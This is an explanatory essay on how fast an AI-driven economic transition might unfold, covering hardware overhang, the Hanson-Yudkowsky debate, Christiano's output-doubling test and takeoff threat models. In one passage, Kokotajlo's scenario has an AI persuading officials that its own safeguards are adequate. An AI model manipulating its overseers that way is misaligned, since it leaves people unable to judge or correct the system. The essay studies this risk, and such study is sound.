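# Gradual and Sudden Technological Transitions: Hardware Speed and Catastrophic Risk

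## The question and the ideas it rests on

A technological transition is the period in which a new technology goes from marginal to dominant in the economy. Farming took thousands of years to become dominant, and industry took several generations. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long expected human-level AI, meaning machines that can do most of the mental work people do, to cause another transition. Many of them call it the takeoff, and there is disagreement about whether it would take decades or months. In one old line of thought, the answer depends on computer hardware, particularly how much of it exists and what it costs when the first human-level AI works.

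That could go two ways. In the first, the AI needs the largest computer in existence. In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. An AI that filled the whole site would be a single, very expensive worker. A second copy would need a second site, and a site that size takes about two years to build. In the second, the same AI runs on one chip of a kind that companies already own by the million. Colossus 2 could then run 1.5 million copies on the first day, and anyone else with such chips could run more.

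The second world changes faster because copying a program takes minutes, while building a computer takes years. In the first world, the AI workforce can grow no faster than the hardware does, but in the second, surplus hardware already exists, which is called a hardware overhang. Its owners can also use it to run AIs faster instead of running more of them, since, as Salamon (2011) pointed out, a software mind, unlike a brain, thinks faster on a faster machine.

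The two questions are what sets the pace of the transition and whether a slower pace is safer. In the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg, reporting on a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, listed reasons to fear a sharp change ("singularity" is an older word for a runaway AI transition). Most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever moved first would gain so much that developers would have reason to cut corners on safety. Solomonoff had raised a similar worry in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), where he asked readers to imagine a century of inventions, from relativity and the aeroplane to the laser and the digital computer, arriving in a single year. He wrote that new technologies had usually come in slowly, so people had time to understand them and adjust. But he thought people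 had used nuclear energy badly despite having many years to think about it, which counts against the view that a slower pace is safer.

### Compute, software and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in operations per second. An AI developer uses compute first to train a model and then again whenever somebody runs it, and the two amounts can differ enormously.

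Software progress means better algorithms, data and methods that get more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it by how much training compute it saves. If last year's model took 100 units of training compute and this year's methods reach the same level with 10, software has become ten times as efficient. Effective compute is compute multiplied by that efficiency, so either hardware or software can raise it.

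A laboratory whose program plays Go like a strong amateur might need ten times the effective compute to reach professional strength. It could buy ten times the hardware and train the old algorithm on it, or keep its machines and find an algorithm that gets ten times as much out of every operation. Either route would raise effective compute from 1 to 10 and produce the same strength of play, while doing both would raise it to 100. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with curves like those on an economist's chart, each joining all the combinations of hardware and software that play Go equally well.

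The two routes run at different speeds. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, so a laboratory with a fixed budget would wait almost six years for a tenfold gain. But few laboratories have had fixed budgets. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about 17 months. Software may be improving even faster. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain every year, but nobody has measured it well, and the estimate ranges from twofold to fiftyfold. Estimates of the combined growth therefore vary too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately cautious figure of about tenfold a year, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) arrives at more than thirtyfold.

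All these figures treat software as a fixed multiplier on hardware, which isn't quite right, because a better algorithm can help more when there is more hardware to run it on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the compute that the LSTM did. At thirty times that scale, it needed about a twenty-sixth.

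*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of this. The usual formula is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing without more hardware. Nobody thinks the real relation is that stark. Still, the Go laboratory's two routes are equal only over a limited range, and the size of that range strongly affects how far AI could improve on existing machines.

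### Intelligence explosion, brain emulation, catastrophic risk

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress accelerates. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky restates Good's idea that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one again, until the result far exceeded human intelligence. Whether the loop would accelerate depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of the idea have assumed the necessary growth without adequate support.

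A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. The economist Robin Hanson described how to make one, which he called an "upload", in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Researchers would learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, change state as they interact. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting software, or moving a program to a new type of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Emulation could therefore produce human-level software without a theory of intelligence. Hanson imagined this happening in a world where computers had matched the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them to think.

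Catastrophic risk is the chance that a large part of humanity dies, that civilisation collapses without recovery or, at the extreme, that humanity goes extinct. AI is a possible source of this risk because an intelligence explosion could give systems that nobody controls more power than any government has. Muehlhauser (2012) held that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value and that a controlled one would be enormously beneficial.

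### The hardware argument

The link between hardware and the date of human-level AI was first drawn by people who expected intelligence to follow once computers became cheap. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He reasoned that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching all of it would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

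Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because no independent evidence establishes that fraction.

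Solomonoff had already gone a step further and let the machines speed up the hardware. He guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand of them, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion at first and $100 million forty years later. From that point he wrote two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start; x the computing power that a dollar buys; and R the yearly spending on new machines:

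dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Money buys artificial researchers at the going price, and the more researchers there are, the faster the price falls. The constant A makes the price halve every four years when c stays at 1. Together, the equations send c to infinity in a finite time, which is about 11 years with spending of $10 million a year. Cutting spending delays this much less than proportionally. Solomonoff's times range from under 5 years at the highest spending he tried to about 21 years at a hundredth of that. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop holding, but he thought a hundredfold expansion within those 11 years very likely.

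Sandberg's post lays out the general argument in steps. Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, will deliver cheap human-level computers by, say, 2040. Cheap human-level computers will lead to human-level AI within 30 years. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, so one will occur by 2070. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) gives a version with a gap of 20 years instead of 30 between the computers and the AI, though the exact gap is a guess in both versions. It traces the reasoning to Moravec, Solomonoff and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.

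Critics have mostly challenged the middle step, because having a fast computer does not tell anyone how to make it think. *Why early singularities are softer* points out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a matching improvement in machine intelligence. Solomonoff himself doubted that hardware was the main obstacle. He thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years to develop. Moravec, however, attributed the lack of progress to the hardware that AI researchers were using. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers, short of money, kept working with machines of about 1 MIPS.

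Developments since 2010 have supported Moravec more than his critics. Epoch AI attributes recent AI progress mainly to scale, with more compute, power and data consistently improving performance. Even part of the measured software progress seems to come from a few designs, especially the Transformer, that help because the hardware grew. But Moravec was wrong to think AI would have to wait for "brains" costing about $1,000. He reasoned that nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one worker when real workers were plentiful, yet companies now spend far more than that on training. He did foresee that big computers would do the training and cheap machines would run the copies, so an AI can belong to the first of the two worlds during training and to the second afterwards.

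The dispute over the middle step affects how abruptly human-level AI would arrive, as well as when. If cheap hardware soon leads to the software, human-level AI arrives when computers are barely good enough to run it. If the software needs a rare insight, hardware keeps getting cheaper in the meantime, and many machines can already run the software by the time it is written. People who doubt that AI will arrive early therefore have some reason to expect a more abrupt transition.

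### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the pace of the transition on a blog they shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden explosion in one place. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as putting the timescale at weeks or hours. Hanson expected growth to spread through the economy, with many parties improving many machines and trading or copying the results.

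Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that develops tools for making better tools, keeps the improvements to itself and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools and used them to build more. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need a few large insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

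Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's team improved its tools but not the brains using them, while an AI that could rewrite itself would improve the researcher too. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from that December, he compared this self-improvement to interest on a bond. If the interest is spent, the total rises in a straight line, y = m·t, but if it is reinvested, the total grows exponentially, dy/dt = m·y. He argued that a process combining many such loops should either fizzle out or explode, since a pace that people could follow would need just the right rate of diminishing returns. He named spare hardware as another cause of a sudden jump, because computers had advanced far beyond anyone's knowledge of how to make them think.

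One reader commented on the post that m can take any value, which is a good objection as far as the equation goes. y doubles every ten years if m is 0.07 a year, and every month if m is 8.3. The equation does not determine m, so the case for an explosion needs an estimate of it, but Yudkowsky said he did not believe anyone could calculate a trajectory.

Hanson's evidence was thin for a different reason. In *Foom Debate, Again* he counts only three sudden and lasting jumps in the world's growth rate over the last few million years, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and he takes this as weak evidence that the next will too. Three cases can't support a much stronger conclusion, and Yudkowsky denied that they were the right cases, preferring the origin of life and of human intelligence.

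In this debate, a gradual transition can still be very fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's position as gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson's forecast, which Yudkowsky was attacking in 2008, had the economy doubling every month after the next great innovation. At that rate it would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, with no single project in charge and very little time for a legislature to pass a law.

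## What counts as gradual change

A transition could be called gradual because it comes late, moves slowly after it starts, or has no jumps. It could also be called gradual because the economy visibly changes before any AI gains a decisive capability, such as the ability to take power from the people who built it. Writers often use the word for all four, but a transition can be gradual in any one of these senses without being gradual in the others.

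If a programmer found the missing insight about intelligence in 2090, when any laptop could run the result, and AIs were doing most of the world's work a month later, the transition would be late but sudden. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the opposite combination, an early start and a slow pace, might be the safest route to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks a slow pace would also make the big changes come sooner, an idea that appears in his discussion with Yudkowsky under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If weak AI systems transform the world before powerful ones exist, the world starts changing earlier than it would if little happened until the powerful ones arrived.

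Progress without jumps can be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds*, a blog post about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

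A slow transition can also contain a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. Ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and a working replacement took another eight years.

Visible economic effects are also separable from the pace of AI progress. AI products could add trillions of dollars to the economy by 2030, and a new algorithm could then produce a superhuman system in a week. Alternatively, rival governments could improve AI slowly and steadily for thirty years in secret military programmes, with almost no visible effect on the economy.

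### Clock time and doubling time

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the question for AI Impacts, quotes the definitions from *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, whereas the economic transition starts while the technology is still marginal. If AI spread through the economy over thirty years and then went from human level to far beyond it in two days, Bostrom would call the takeoff fast, but an economic historian might reasonably call the whole transition slow.

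In 2018, Christiano proposed a test based on the economy instead. By this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. At today's normal rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

In a slow takeoff, output must complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. If output starts at 100 and grows 3% a year for three years, it reaches 109. If it then doubles in the fourth year, it ends at 219. Output has more than doubled over the four years, but the takeoff was fast because the one-year doubling began before the four-year doubling was complete. A slow takeoff would look more like 100, 119, 141, 168, 200 and then 400.

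Christiano added that the same should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on. This test still allows very fast change. If every doubling takes a quarter of the time of the one before, the series runs four years, one year, three months, and so on, and the endless series adds up to five years and four months. An economy could therefore pass the test at every scale and go from 19% annual growth to arbitrarily fast growth in that time. Bostrom would call that moderate. Christiano himself expected a slow takeoff to last only a few years and thought people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared.

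Neither definition covers whether anyone can respond to the change. That depends on how its pace compares with an institution's response time, which is the time between noticing a problem and having a working remedy. Change is gradual in this sense if people can observe it and act while it is still under way. Five years might be enough to rewrite a safety standard but far too little to retrain a workforce.

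### How often technologies jump

Jumps are easier to study than takeoffs because many technologies have long records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, suppose a machine's performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new design now reaches 800, it has delivered 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in 5 years. The discontinuity is 95 years.

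The group examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Many of these jumps came from short or noisy records, where one odd data point means little. Twelve trends, about a third, had a jump of over a century that was a clear departure from the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of those jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. Because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, a third is better read as an upper bound than as an estimate for technology in general.

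Several famous inventions turned out to be part of gradual trends. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. However, AlexNet and chess are the study's only two AI cases, and both concern narrow skills.

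Nuclear weapons are the standard example of sudden change. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it finds no clear improvement in cost. An early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs included, while TNT cost around $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

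AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the difference. People search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, so that measure will rise smoothly if there are many small improvements to find. This may be a fair guide to what markets will do, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe. The bomb was dangerous partly because of the property that did jump, which let one aircraft carry enough explosive to destroy a city.

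Some jumps come from smooth progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster from 1903 onwards, but they held no Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, in 1919, they averaged four times the speed of the fastest liners. With enough range, the Wright brothers' first plane, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Intercontinental missiles were even more predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, and anyone following rocket speeds could have forecast the broken record. An AI that steadily improves at parts of a job might likewise be worth little to an employer until it can do the whole job.

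The size of a jump also depends on the trend that researchers fit to past data. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which bends upwards ever more steeply and fits the record better. The ship mostly lost money, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years, so even a very big jump may not lead to further progress.

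Usually, though, a jump is followed by faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, the change of rate may matter more than the jump, because a faster rate widens the gap from the old trend every year.

### Changes in the growth of the world economy

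World output is more likely to show changes in growth rate than sudden jumps. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson argued that systems with many parts improve more smoothly than the parts do, and that the world economy has more parts than any other system. He could not find the effect of any particular technology in its growth between 1950 and 2003. Over thousands of years, however, the growth rate has changed enormously.

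Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of estimated output with three periods, each with its own constant growth rate:

| Period | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Sharpness of the change (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

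The last column comes from the formula that Hanson used to combine an old economy, x, with a new one, y:

C = (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

If a is 1, total output is the sum of the two economies' outputs. If a is very large, total output equals the output of whichever economy is bigger, so growth switches abruptly when the new one overtakes the old. If a is near 0, the change is very slow. On these figures, farming arrived sharply and industry gradually, although each made growth more than a hundred times faster. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, which supplied better tools to farms.

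The model's doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, compared with an actual doubling time of about 15 years, because the model treats the present as the middle of a long transition in which the old economy still slows the new one. A simpler model, which adds the periods together, gives industry a doubling time of about 15 years but requires an extra period with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. How gradual the Industrial Revolution looks therefore depends partly on how one divides the growth curve into periods.

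Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling, or even weekly at the fast end, assumes that another such change would speed up growth about as much as the last two did. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, scaled to the new speed, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and it might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Whether this would pass Christiano's test depends on how growth rose within those three years, since output would have to complete a doubling before the annual doublings began.

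This is a weak forecast. Hanson had 54 data points, and the early ones rest on guesses about prehistoric populations. His preferred model also implied that the next period should have begun in 1976 or 1996, if industry was to produce as many doublings as farming or hunting had. The May 2000 version predicted a doubling time of one to three weeks, which Hanson's December revision shortened to days. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that the past gives less reason to expect explosive growth than people might suppose, though an addendum accepts that the Industrial Revolution may plausibly have been a sudden change of phase.

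Kokotajlo tested Christiano's definition against the historical record by checking whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC with no earlier doubling in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution counted as slow. These results match Hanson's account, in which farming arrived abruptly and industry smoothly, but they don't independently support it, because Kokotajlo and Hanson both relied mostly on estimates by the economist Brad De Long.

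### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Kokotajlo came to think that world output was a poor measure of an AI takeoff. In his view, the point of no return is what matters, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI can cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but different capabilities may cause each, and the delays before them may differ by years.

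In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. At that price it can replace hardly any workers, so it barely affects the economy. But one such system might be enough to guide a political faction, or to persuade officials that its own safeguards are adequate. Speeding up the whole economy takes much more, including AIs that cost less than workers, new products and the factories to make them. Economists have also found that technologies like the steam engine and the electric dynamo require costly restructuring, which can lower output before it rises.

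Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. One reply was that Britain's population growth had risen from 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, so someone watching Britain would have seen a change. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the leading countries is a better measure than the world's. Using that measure fixes part of Christiano's test but does not address the case of the $10,000 AI.

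Another problem is that even smooth progress in AI could show up late in output figures. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI is a small part of the economy but grows much faster than the rest, so it hardly affects total output until it is about to take over. A reply there, evidently by Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from 2 to 4 times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to the human level. Together with ordinary growth in human output, this more than doubles the total, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

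The result is sensitive to the assumption that AI output triples each year. If it grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and total output would have risen by only about a quarter in the previous four years. The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff on this test at 40 to 50%, up from 30%, with nearly all of that probability in cases close to the dividing line.

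The exchange is mainly a disagreement about how much people and AIs complement each other. If a person working with an AI produces more than the two would separately, weaker AIs add a lot to output early on and the takeoff is slower. If most of the gain comes only when a company removes people from the process altogether, output stays flat for longer and then rises steeply. Christiano has also argued, in conversation with Kokotajlo, that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation and profit from it before a substantially better one exists.

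Output also has a technical weakness as a measure of change. Statisticians measure it by pricing a basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half the basket, by cost, ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The basket's cost falls by 45%. If AI instead makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the cost falls by almost 50%, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do adds only about five percentage points to the fall.

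Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether people are worried, whether the AIs differ from one another, whether many projects share the lead, and how strange the world has become. These conditions are closer to what people concerned about catastrophe want to know. But two people looking at the same year can disagree about all five much more easily than about whether output has doubled. Output is probably best used to measure economic change, not to judge how much warning people will have.

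### The definitions applied to 2026

By the end of 2026, there was a large gap between capability and output. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's newest model. The increase was certainly fast, but it is impossible to say whether it was a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because the index was new in 2025 and had no earlier trend to compare with.

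The economy shows very little of this. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. This increase came from spending on and around AI, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Christiano's test requires 19% annual growth for four years. By that definition, the takeoff has not started and cannot yet be called slow or fast, so Kokotajlo's warning about the lag looks well founded. His claim that the point of no return will probably come before the growth does remains open.

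Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect the lag to last. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital has to rewrite its procedures, retrain staff and decide who is liable before a better diagnostic model saves it much money. If they are right, capability could jump while economic change stayed gradual. Slow adoption would protect people only from effects that depend on people and organisations changing in this way. A criminal could use a model that can break into computers without waiting for such changes, and an AI company can quickly use a better model in its own research, which is where a software intelligence explosion would begin.

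The same authors see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so the pace of change may differ greatly between professions. Mathematics is among the most checkable kinds of work. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems on 6 October (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026).

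The answers record what respondents expect, and few of them can have lost a job in so short a time. But people decide whether to stay in a field based on their expectations, and a doctorate takes around five years. Students who chose mathematics in 2023 could not respond to this change until they were most of the way through their doctorates, even though the change is much too small to appear in any country's GDP.

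## How spare computing hardware can make a transition sudden

Smooth improvements in hardware and software can still produce a sudden transition if plenty of hardware is already available when the software is ready. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software for them. If the owners of that hardware use it to run AI, many copies of the first powerful system will soon be running.

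People also use the term in other ways. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports several definitions from the writer's friends. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This is a much weaker condition, and the post dismisses it as useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. For example, according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, today's chess program Stockfish plays as well on a 486 desktop processor from 1994 as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Desktop computers were therefore powerful enough to beat the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer did, but nobody had the program. Knowing that the hardware was sufficient would not have helped anyone forecast when such a program would exist.

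Under the post's preferred definition, there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. A laboratory that spends 1% of what it could on training could make its next run a hundred times bigger. This kind of overhang affects how capable the next system is, whereas AI Impacts' definition is about how many copies of a finished system can run. A laboratory that uses all its hardware for one training run has no room to scale up, but it can use that hardware to run copies once training ends.

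From here on, "overhang" has AI Impacts' meaning. An overhang can build up because hardware keeps improving while software is stuck, or because regulators pause AI development while chip factories keep running. It can also appear suddenly when a new algorithm needs far less hardware than earlier ones, as LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes.

### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Shulman and Sandberg presented their argument about overhangs at a philosophy and computing conference in Munich in October 2010. The argument assumes that hardware will keep getting cheaper. Sandberg thought this was a fairly safe assumption and was amazed by how optimistic the semiconductor industry's forecasts were.

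The next premise is that software may depend on insights that come in sequence, which Sandberg calls serial bottlenecks in *Why early singularities are softer*. The necessary inventions are rare, and researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next. Hiring more people doesn't help much, so 10,000 researchers working for a year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten. If AI is like this, progress will be slow, intermittent and hard to predict, however fast computers get.

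Much of the talk covered the evidence on how much hardware had improved AI. The link was real but weak in many fields. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, and the growth of computing had brought more clever people into AI. Better software often seemed to produce the bigger jumps. Sandberg's account gives no figures for any of these fields, so it is enough to show that hardware was not the only factor, but it can't be used to estimate how long software would lag behind.

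The remaining premise is that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the hardware it can use. Extra hardware might let it think faster, think better or exist in more copies.

If the software is easy, the first human-level AI should arrive when researchers can barely afford to run it, on hardware such as a future version of Sequoia (a supercomputer that IBM was then developing) or of Google's servers. The intelligence explosion would at first go no faster than hardware growth. If the software is hard, hardware will be far more powerful than necessary by the time anyone writes it, and the explosion could be sharp. Sandberg concluded that an early transition would be softer than a late one, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

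*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) describes a version of the late case under the heading "There is no runway". In this scenario, AI keeps improving at about the current rate and nobody sees a clear path to human-level AI until a single discovery in mathematics, neuroscience or computer science lets people build it with existing technology. Before the discovery, even a government willing to pay for another Manhattan Project would have had little to spend the money on, because the problem could not be divided among a large staff.

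The argument that abundant hardware would make a late transition sudden is stronger than the argument that scarce hardware would make an early one gradual. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists three routes to a sudden takeoff: abundant hardware, an AI that designs faster hardware, and an AI that writes smarter AI software. A hardware shortage rules out only the first. The software route looks especially quick because developers can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes.

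### How many copies a delay allows

The size of the overhang is easy to calculate if one accepts the premises. Let year 0 be the year when a project can first afford the hardware for one copy. If the software arrives t years later, and the amount of hardware that the same budget buys doubles every d years, the project can run

N = 2<sup>t/d</sup>

copies on the day the software is finished. If hardware doubles every two years, software that arrives on time gets one copy, and software that is 10, 20 or 30 years late gets 32, 1,024 or 32,768.

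| Doubling time of affordable hardware | No delay | 10 years late | 20 years late | 30 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| 2 years | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 2.6 years | 1 | 14 | 190 | about 2,600 |
| 4 years | 1 | 6 | 32 | 181 |

Only the number of doublings matters, so a ten-year delay with yearly doubling is equivalent to a twenty-year delay with doubling every two years. Over a long delay, small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in the number of copies. The 2.6-year row corresponds to growth of 30% a year, the historical rate at which AI chips have become more cost-effective, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 41% a year, the rate behind the two-year row, a thirty-year delay allows more than twelve times as many copies as it does at 30%.

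The formula also holds the budget fixed. In 2025 the world's total stock of AI compute tripled, because companies bought far more chips as well as better ones. If a project's hardware grew at that rate, a two-year software delay would leave enough hardware to run nine copies, and a five-year delay enough for 243. During a spending boom, even a fairly short software delay can create a large overhang.

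With a two-year doubling time, both the early world and the late one have 1,024 copies in year 20. The early world starts with one copy and builds up gradually, so people have had two decades to find out what these systems do, while the late world goes from none to 1,024 in the time it takes to install a program. (This ignores any speedup in hardware progress from the AIs themselves, which would help the early world catch up sooner.) The overhang changes how many AIs there are before anyone has experience with one, which matters more for safety than the final number.

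The owners could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. If the program can use the hardware that way, hardware that runs 1,024 copies at human speed might instead run 32 copies at 32 times human speed. Each copy would then do a year's thinking in about eleven days.

### What the extra copies are worth

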